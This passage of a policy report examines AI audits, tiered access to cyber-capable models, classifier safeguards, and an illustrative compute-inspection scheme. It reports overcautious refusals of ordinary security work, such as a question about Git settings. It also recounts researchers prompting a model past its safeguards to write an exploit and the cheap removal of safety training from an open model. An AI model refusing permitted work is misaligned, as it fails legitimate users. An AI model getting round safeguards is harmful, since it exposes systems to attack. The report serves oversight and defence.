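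Informal pressure can matter as much as contracts. METR acknowledges that its investigators knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. Staff may also become afraid to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes that, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

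An auditor may also depend on the company financially. METR took no payment for the Hugging Face inquiry, but it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models, without which it could not have analysed the transcripts in time. Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the company to pay the auditor from AAL-3 upwards. They would also have an oversight body receive the unredacted reports.

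Giving the regulator the full report and the public a redacted one would resolve much of the dispute over publication. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the Canadian government, accepts that evaluators should withhold details that could enable misuse or spoil future tests. A regulator may need to know that a working method for defeating a safeguard exists, even though the public does not need the method itself. The auditor could state on the first page of the redacted report whether the company had removed anything important to the conclusions. METR put such a statement at the top of its report, and OpenAI accepted it.

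## Grading who may use the most capable models

An audit may find that a model is dangerous in one respect and harmless in most others. With user tiers, a developer can release such a model but give each class of customers different capabilities. As of December 2026, companies set these tiers as policy and enforce them through contracts. To build them, a company has to choose which capability to restrict, set a default level of access for everyone, define who may have more, check applicants' identity and purpose, monitor use, and withdraw access from those who abuse it.

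### One model with two levels of safeguards

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released the same underlying model in two versions. Fable 5 was for the general public, and Mythos 5, which had some safeguards lifted, was for a small group of cyber defenders. Classifiers in Fable 5 checked for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation. When they flagged one, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user was told. At launch, Anthropic said this affected less than 5 per cent of sessions.

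Classifiers that trigger in a small percentage of sessions can still interrupt many harmless users. Suppose that they trigger in 5 per cent of sessions and that one session in 10,000 is malicious. Out of a million sessions, they would interrupt 50,000, of which at most 100 would be malicious.

Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls these requests a "safety margin". Someone who finds a minor way around the classifiers will then usually reach only this margin, not the dangerous capabilities behind it.

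The company moved the boundary on 1 September, when it released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, again a single model with two levels of safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the public version may now look for software vulnerabilities but not develop exploits, the code that uses them. Requests for exploits or penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) still go to an Opus model. Anthropic expected about 60 per cent fewer cyber interventions per session in its coding tool. Some of that reduction comes from allowing a task that was previously blocked, so it doesn't show that the classifiers are 60 per cent more accurate.

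In biology, the newer classifiers trigger 85 per cent less often on harmless elementary and medical questions, but research questions still go to an Opus model. The latest pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, keeps the same division. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says customers can use Mythos only through verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences.

### Who may have more

In April 2026, Anthropic offered an earlier model, Mythos Preview, to only about 40 organisations. OpenAI chose wider access with identity checks, as Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported, and reserved its less restricted GPT-5.4-Cyber for the most thoroughly verified users. The two companies have since adopted similar tiers, described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and OpenAI's guide to its Daybreak programme.

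| Tier | Who may apply | Typical work | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, default | No application needed | Reviewing code, fixing known flaws | Standard safeguards |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | No default limit on users |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Up to 75 users |
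| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Up to 25 users; the US government helps review applicants |
| OpenAI, standard | No application needed | Secure code review, fixing flaws | Standard safeguards on all models |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis | Fewer refusals on some models, but not on GPT-6 Astra |
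| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Fewer refusals on Astra; GPT-6 Cyber needs separate approval |

OpenAI's tiers depend on the model as well as the user, so a customer may keep the same tier but have fewer privileges on the newest models. Blue customers get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol, but not from its successors, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.2 Sol. In August, OpenAI delayed Astra after it reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Anyone with access to Astra can now use it with standard safeguards, and Blue customers get no extra privileges. OpenAI says it is working to extend reduced refusals on Astra to Blue.

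In every tier, Anthropic bans extortion, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage and mass destruction of data, even for customers who have permission to test a power grid.

### Checking, monitoring and removing users

Identity is easier to check than purpose, because a penetration tester and an attacker may type the same commands. To verify identity, Anthropic may ask an individual for a government photo ID and a live selfie, and an organisation for its registration number. To help establish purpose, an in-house team applying for Red Team Access must confirm that someone with authority over the target system approves each test in advance. It must also document its company's security programme and provide evidence of its skills, such as professional certificates or a redacted test report. These checks make a false application more difficult, but they can't show what a tester will do after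 approval.

A thief who steals an approved account gets its privileges. OpenAI requires individuals in Daybreak Blue to have a physical security key. Anthropic requires customers to replace their software's digital keys at least every seven days, so a stolen key works for a week at most. Anthropic will stop accepting such keys for Defense Access on 15 December 2026.

Customers could also pass their access on to others. OpenAI bans approved customers from building that access into products for outsiders. Anthropic makes security firms apply separately for each service they sell, and does not yet accept products whose users can prompt the model themselves. Like the checks on customers who rent chips, these rules work only if the company knows who the actual users are.

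Anthropic keeps Mythos customers' data for 30 days by default to help detect attacks spread over many requests. Many businesses dislike this, so Anthropic is developing a system that keeps the data on the customer's own infrastructure. The customer would then do any human review by default. This protects trade secrets but is a weak defence against a customer who misuses the model.

Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. It can do so within minutes because the model runs on servers the company controls or can cut off.

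### The suspension of Fable 5

Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ended much more abruptly. On 12 June, three days after their release, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from both models, including its own foreign employees. This led Anthropic to switch the models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no specific details of the security concern.

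The cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code that exploited the vulnerability. When Anthropic tested other models, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could reproduce the exploit. If these results are right, attackers barred from Fable 5 could still get the same help from other models. However, most of the public detail comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in showing that the problem was minor.

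Mythos 5 returned first, on 26 June, when the government approved it for a set of US organisations. Fable 5 remained unavailable even though it had more safeguards. Fortune took this as a sign that officials were still wary of making the underlying technology broadly available. The decision makes sense if the government trusted the vetting of users more than the classifiers. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

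By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. It also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding, so the repair meant an outage for the public and then more interruptions.

The order failed as a user tier because it relied on users' nationality, which the company could not check in time. A government that wants to be able to exclude some users at short notice has to decide in advance which facts companies must verify, and accept that everyone else will lose some privacy. The government that issued the order could also have restricted only the disputed capability while the two sides examined the evidence. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process set out in law.

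### The GPT-5.6 preview and the approved list

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public after a two-week restricted rollout. De Mooy attributes this to an informal process in which the government applied pressure and companies probably decided that resisting would be worse for them than complying. She thinks the rollout showed that nobody had defined when the review period under Executive Order 14409 starts, what justifies extending it, or what happens when it expires.

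She is most concerned about who was given access. Roughly 100 organisations had approval in early August, and no one had published the criteria for choosing them. She calls this an industrial policy without accountability, and expects it to leave out researchers, smaller firms and civil society groups that have no standing to negotiate.

De Mooy would set a maximum review period, after which the developer could release the model unless the government invoked a defined legal power and gave its reasons. Developers could appeal to another authority. A default in favour of release pressures testers to finish, which is risky if a model needs more time. But without a deadline, a temporary preview could become a permanent privilege for those already on the list.

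The companies publish more than the government does, but still keep a lot of discretion. Anthropic lists the documents it wants and warns that having them does not guarantee approval. An October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* page also gave reasons for refusal, including a country's legal environment, the risk that someone could compel a customer to share its access, and work done mainly for military, intelligence or law enforcement clients. OpenAI names only broad factors, such as an applicant's ability to strengthen "the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". A small testing firm could use Anthropic's page to prepare an application, but could hardly predict OpenAI's decision from the factors it names.

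### Exempting ordinary use

Both companies exempt ordinary work based on the type of task, regardless of quantity. A programmer can ask for a code review or a fix for a known flaw without applying to any programme. This most resembles nuclear inspection's exemptions based on use.

Exempting small users would work badly, though it would be easier to run, because usage volume is a poor guide to harm. Fable 5.1 costs $50 per million output tokens. A company that translates manuals might generate a billion tokens a month and pay $50,000. An attacker who wanted one working exploit might need only 20,000 tokens, which would cost $1. A volume threshold would therefore subject the translator to checks and exempt the attacker. A small stock of plutonium limits the possible damage, but a short answer from a model can be copied and reused against thousands of computers.

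Anthropic has proposed a scale for judging the severity of jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards. The scale, which does not count volume either, is based on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work the attacker still has to do, and how easily others could find the technique.

Volume does help detect distillation, which requires a great many answers from the model. But a limit on each account is easy to avoid, since distillers often use thousands of fake accounts. A company has to connect the accounts first, just as an inspectorate has to add up chips held by subsidiaries. Anthropic's caps of 75 and 25 users, by contrast, limit how many people can misuse or lose the access, but not how much each of them uses it.

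### Misuse prevented and defenders shut out

The case for restricted access is that defenders can fix flaws before attackers have an equally good tool for finding them. *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that by June, Anthropic's partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 high or critical flaws. The figure comes from Anthropic and doesn't show how many of those flaws were fixed.

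The amount of misuse prevented is much harder to measure. Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic ran a public contest in which outsiders spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a range of harmful behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. These results show that the safeguards were hard to defeat, but not how many attackers gave up or what they did instead.

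The burden on legitimate users is easier to see. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, the security researcher Helton (2026) described in April how he had asked Anthropic's coding tool about new settings in Git, a common program for tracking changes to code. The tool refused and told him to apply for an adjustment. Axios reported in August that many cybersecurity defenders had met high refusal rates across the leading models.

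Verification delays some legitimate users and excludes others. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days, which is a long time for a company whose network is under attack. The target for Red Team Access is two weeks, but high demand has caused delays. A testing firm with no recognised accreditation must have been registered for at least a year and have two certified testers, so a talented newcomer working alone can't qualify. Mythos 5.1 was at first available only to US organisations, although foreign hospitals and banks run much of the same software.

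Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that AI companies now help decide which security firms have the best tools. A firm that is refused access can lose business even if its staff are as skilled as a competitor's. Publishing the criteria, the number of applications and the reasons for refusal would let outsiders check for favouritism and reveal little that an attacker could use.

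### A proposal for three public tiers

In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026), of the SAFE AI Foundation, would have public bodies decide who may use which systems. They propose three tiers:

- **AI for Learning:** limited models that anyone may use anonymously or download.
- **AI for Exploration:** stronger models for research and business, with registration and identity checks that increase with capability.
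- **Full-Scale Frontier AI:** the strongest models, available only to vetted organisations, with records of every use.

Assessors would rate a system from 1 to 3 on its capability, its autonomy, the field it works in, and its declared use and demonstrated safety. The highest rating would determine the tier. For example, a tutoring system rated 3 on autonomy because it can act for long periods without supervision would be in the frontier tier, even if it were rated 1 on everything else.

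Toh and Jain have not tested their proposal. They describe the curves in their main diagram as "illustrative, not measured", and their equations have access narrow as risk grows but don't set the amount. They give no test scores that separate one tier from the next, so two assessors could place the same model in different tiers. It is also unclear where they would place Fable 5.1. It might stay in the middle tier if assessors rated it with its safeguards on, but if they rated the underlying model, it would join Mythos 5.1 in the frontier tier and the public would lose access to it.

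The experimental evidence in the paper comes from other researchers and concerns open weights, which anyone can download. One team removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open model from Meta, for less than $200. Another team did something similar to a closed model through its developer's fine-tuning service, but in that case the developer can notice this and revoke access. With open weights, the developer can no longer monitor use, correct a flaw or withdraw the model. A safety test of the original model is also weak evidence of how safe the altered copies are.

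Toh and Jain would therefore keep frontier weights private. They acknowledge that open weights let people run models privately, adapt them to neglected languages and depend less on a few companies. They also cite a 2024 US government report that concluded the evidence did not yet justify restrictions. Their proposal would concentrate the strongest models in fewer hands, and they expect some weights to leak and some developers to publish anyway. Once an equally capable open model exists, anyone refused access to the restricted model can download the open one, so a user tier can at most give defenders a head start.

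## A worked scheme for four holders of compute

The following scheme is illustrative and does not appear in any law or treaty. It covers four invented holders: a university with an installed capacity of 64 H100-equivalents, a start-up with 2,000, a regional cloud company with 40,000 and a frontier developer with 500,000. Holders must declare every training run above 10²⁵ FLOP, and inspectors should discover any undeclared run above that threshold within 90 days.

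At 40 per cent of peak speed, about 3,200 H100s can perform 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. Routine inspection therefore starts at half that number (1,600 chips), and full declarations start at an eighth (400). Holders with fewer than 400 chips are conditionally exempt. Above 10,000 chips, a run of that size takes less than a month, so inspectors also need evidence covering the time between visits.

### What each holder must do

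| Holder | Declaration | Inspection | Rights on site | Model audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University, 64 chips | One page a year on capacity, locations and main use | None routinely, but inspectors may check the statement at a week's notice | Count chips and see purchase records | None |
| Start-up, 2,000 | Twice a year, with advance notice of new chips, large rentals and any run above 10²⁵ FLOP | About every 90 days, up to 22 inspector-days a year | Count chips, read job records and question staff | AAL-1 if it trains a model above 10²⁵ FLOP |
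| Regional cloud, 40,000 | Quarterly, with a list of large customers | Monthly, up to 100 inspector-days a year, with cameras and power meters in between | Count chips and see how much each customer rents; read job records only for large customers | None, unless it trains models itself |
| Frontier developer, 500,000 | Monthly, showing how it used all its chips, with notice before each run above 10²⁵ FLOP | Permanent team, up to 354 inspector-days a year, with cameras, power meters and tamper-evident logs | Enter any declared site at 24 hours' notice and choose jobs to rerun | AAL-2 now, AAL-3 once auditors can carry it out |

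The university would need about 12 years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP with its own chips, so inspectors would miss little by not visiting. It still has to file a statement that inspectors can check, which avoids the flaw in the IAEA's original small quantities protocol. Eleven states still had that version at the end of 2025, according to Sada El-Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*.

The start-up would need about 145 days to complete a forbidden run, so at least one of its regular visits would fall during the run. Its 22 inspector-days allow two inspectors to stay for nearly three days per visit.

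A customer could finish the same run in a week on the cloud company's chips without telling the company what it was training. Monthly visits would miss most such runs, so inspectors would depend on the customer records and use the power readings to check them. Small customers' job records stay closed to inspectors, which protects the privacy of most of the company's clients and withholds little that inspectors need.

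The developer could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 14 hours, using about 0.16 per cent of its yearly chip time. To rule out a single hidden run in a year, its records would have to account for more than 99.8 per cent of its chip time. Dean and Larsen's 6 per cent error is far too large for that, so inspectors could not promise to meet the 90-day goal at the developer. The scheme therefore relies more on the model audit there than at the other holders.

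Brundage and colleagues suggest one criterion for requiring AAL-2, which is that a company has, within the past year, produced a system less than three months behind the best at the time. They would also time checks according to how quickly things change. Auditors would review a company's management periodically, carry out extra reviews after a major release or serious incident, and monitor its systems' behaviour automatically. An audit's conclusions would lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer held.

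### Two ways to share 480 inspector-days

The ceilings in the table come from a square-root formula like the one for nuclear plants that handle plutonium. Each holder's ceiling is half an inspector-day times the square root of its chip count, and the four ceilings add up to about 480 inspector-days. The inspectorate could instead divide the same 480 days in proportion to chip count.

| Holder | Square root | By chip count | Chips per inspector-day under the square root |
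|---|---|---|---|
| University | 4 | 0.1 | 16 |
| Start-up | 22 | 2 | 89 |
| Regional cloud | 100 | 35 | 400 |
| Frontier developer | 354 | 443 | 1,414 |

Using the square root gives small and medium-sized holders more audit days than a split in proportion to chips would. The developer owns 92 per cent of the chips but gets 74 per cent of the days. Some of the audit work does not grow with the size of the holding, as at nuclear plants, and two days a year would hardly cover that work at the start-up.

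Sharing checks by chip count works better when inspectors are searching for a fixed number of misused chips. To have a 90 per cent chance of finding a hidden group of 1,600 chips by checking at random, inspectors need about 720 checks at the developer, 57 at the cloud and two at the start-up. These numbers are close to the proportions in the chip-count column. If checks were shared by square root, a group of that size would be much easier to hide at the developer than anywhere else.

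The inspectorate could also combine the two methods. If it exempted the university, gave the other three holders ten days each and shared the remaining 450 by chip count, the start-up would get about 12 days, the cloud 43 and the developer 425. The inspectorate would probably spend most of the developer's extra days sampling its jobs.

Exempting the university frees only four inspector-days under the square-root method. Under the chip-count method it frees less than half an hour, which is too short for a visit. The exemption matters more when there are many similar holders. A thousand such universities would need 4,000 inspector-days under the square-root method, although each would take 12 years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP alone. If the inspectorate exempts them, it will learn that several have linked their chips only if they or someone else reports it.

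Some inspector-days should stay free for unplanned visits. In 2018, 183 of the IAEA's 3,011 in-field verifications were short-notice complementary accesses, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*. The same share of 480 inspector-days would be about 29 days.

### If the developer splits up

If the developer splits into ten firms with 50,000 chips each, the square-root rule gives each firm about 112 inspector-days, and the total rises from 354 to about 1,118. Under this rule, splitting a holding into *n* equal parts multiplies its inspector-days by the square root of *n*. If inspector-days were shared by chip count instead, the total would be 443 both before and after the split.

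The extra days make sense if the ten firms are truly independent, because inspectors then have ten sets of managers and records to deal with. But if the inspectorate still had only 480 days and cut every holder's share by the same proportion, the developer's split would reduce the start-up's inspection from 22 days to about nine and the cloud's from 100 to about 39, though neither had changed anything.

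Splitting chips among firms helps the developer only if each firm falls below an exemption threshold. With 300 firms holding 1,667 chips each, inspections would take about 6,100 inspector-days in total, but with 313 firms holding just under 1,600 each, they would take none. All 313 would still have to file full declarations, and so many firms declaring almost the same number of chips would be hard to overlook. The developer would need at least 1,251 firms to avoid the declarations too. Counting chips by common owner removes the benefit in either case.

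The square root also gives holders a reason to merge. Two rivals that each hold 250,000 chips would face 500 inspector-days in total, while a merged company would face 354. This reduction is unlikely to decide a merger, but inspection per chip falls as the industry becomes more concentrated.

### If the start-up rents chips

The start-up now rents 30,000 chips from the cloud. It still owns 2,000, but it can use 32,000. If it could train on all of them together, it would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about nine days. If the audit schedule depended only on ownership, auditors would still visit it every 90 days.

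Under the illustrative scheme, the start-up must give notice of the rental, and the cloud must list the start-up as a large customer. The inspectorate then treats the start-up as a holder of 32,000 chips, so its ceiling rises from 22 inspector-days to about 89. The cloud's ceiling stays at 100 because the chips are still in its buildings. Inspectors could spend most of the start-up's extra days at the cloud, checking the jobs the start-up runs there. If the start-up plans a run above 10²⁵ FLOP, it also needs an AAL-1 audit.

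A quarterly customer list would arrive too late to catch a short rental. The cloud should therefore notify the inspectorate before any customer's bookings exceed 144,000 chip-days in a 90-day period, the equivalent of using 1,600 chips throughout. This customer would pass that level on the fifth day. The inspectorate would have to add up each customer's rentals from different clouds, but it would miss those from companies abroad that do not report to it.

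### If a small holder fine-tunes an open model

The scheme works much less well when the university downloads a very capable open-weight model and fine-tunes it. Training a 100-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens, for example, takes about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which is six and a half hours on 64 H100s or 13 hours on 32. Any practical limit on chips that caught this work would also cover a great many ordinary laboratories.

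The university's exemption could be conditional on reporting any plan to remove a listed model's safeguards or to train the model for hacking or work with pathogens. That would help an honest university notice a risk, but it would not stop anyone who did not report their plans.

A better time to act is before the weights are public. The frontier developer's auditor could fine-tune the model as a small holder might, then test whether it had become dangerous. If it had, the developer could keep the weights private. This check covers only models from developers inside the scheme, and it does nothing about weights that people have already downloaded.

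### Who would do the work

Nuclear Engineering International reported that IAEA inspectors spent more than 14,000 calendar days in the field in 2023, so 480 inspector-days would be about 3 per cent of that total. The comparison is rough because a calendar day in the field may not match an inspector-day on site.

Published counts of those inspectors differ widely. An IAEA bulletin gives about 275 regularly deployed inspectors in a safeguards department of around 870. Heise online gives 350, and The Korea Times' *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026) gives 800, which probably includes most of the department. If the count is 275, each inspector spends about 51 days a year in the field. At that rate the four holders would need nine or ten inspectors, plus about 20 other staff at the department's ratio. The IAEA's support work in 2025 included collecting nearly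 1,000 samples and buying more than 2,800 satellite images, Xinhua reported.

A whole country would be harder to cover. Suppose it had ten developers, 50 clouds and 500 start-ups of the same sizes. The square-root ceilings would add up to about 19,700 inspector-days, more than the IAEA spends worldwide. The start-ups would take up 57 per cent of those days while holding an eighth of the chips. If the inspectorate instead chose a fifth of the start-ups each year by lottery, the total would fall to about 10,800, but a start-up that was not chosen could finish a forbidden run unseen.

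At the IAEA's rate, 10,800 days would require about 210 inspectors. A national inspectorate with shorter journeys might get 150 days from each inspector and so need about 72. The OPCW has about 100 inspectors for the world. It carried out 4,891 industry inspections between 1997 and August 2025, or about 170 a year, as well as 3,518 inspections related to chemical weapons, according to OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025). The invented country would need 1,000 visits a year to its clouds and selected start-ups alone.

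AI institutes and evaluation groups are better placed to do the model audits than the site visits. Auditing ten developers at $1 million each, the lowest estimate for AAL-2, would cost two-thirds of the US Commerce Department testing centre's $15 million annual budget, or about a ninth of the British institute's nearly $90 million. If an auditor's day cost $2,000, each audit would take 500 days of work, more than inspectors would spend at all four original holders. METR's inquiry at OpenAI had three people on site for six days.

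Brundage and colleagues propose recruiting part-time auditors from universities, including graduate students, and giving them extra training. They also want reports on the supply and quality of auditors published at least quarterly. They warn that requiring more audits than qualified people can perform encourages auditors to cut corners. The same risk applies to site visits, so a government could start with the developers and cloud providers and add the start-ups as it hires more staff.

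### Signs that a scheme is failing

- Many holders declare slightly fewer than 400 or 1,600 chips.
- The declared holdings add up, but other evidence contradicts them. Syria declared more than 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents, and the OPCW verified their destruction. It could never verify that the declaration was complete, and it documented chemical attacks after Syria had joined the convention.
- Inspectors lose access for months. The IAEA (2026) stopped all field verification in Iran in February because of the war, and by June it had resumed only at the Bushehr power plant. The cloud in the example could complete a 10²⁵ FLOP run every week of such a gap.
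- Nobody uses the power to demand a special visit, even when there are serious suspicions.
- The inspectorate depends on a few large payers. The United States and China owe 45 per cent of the IAEA's budget and have increasingly paid late, The Korea Times says. They would probably also be the largest holders under an AI treaty.
- Companies choose lenient auditors, or a second auditor with the same evidence reaches a different conclusion.
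- An audit report remains in force after the company has given the model new tools or relaxed its safeguards.
- Training has become several times more efficient, but the thresholds have not changed.
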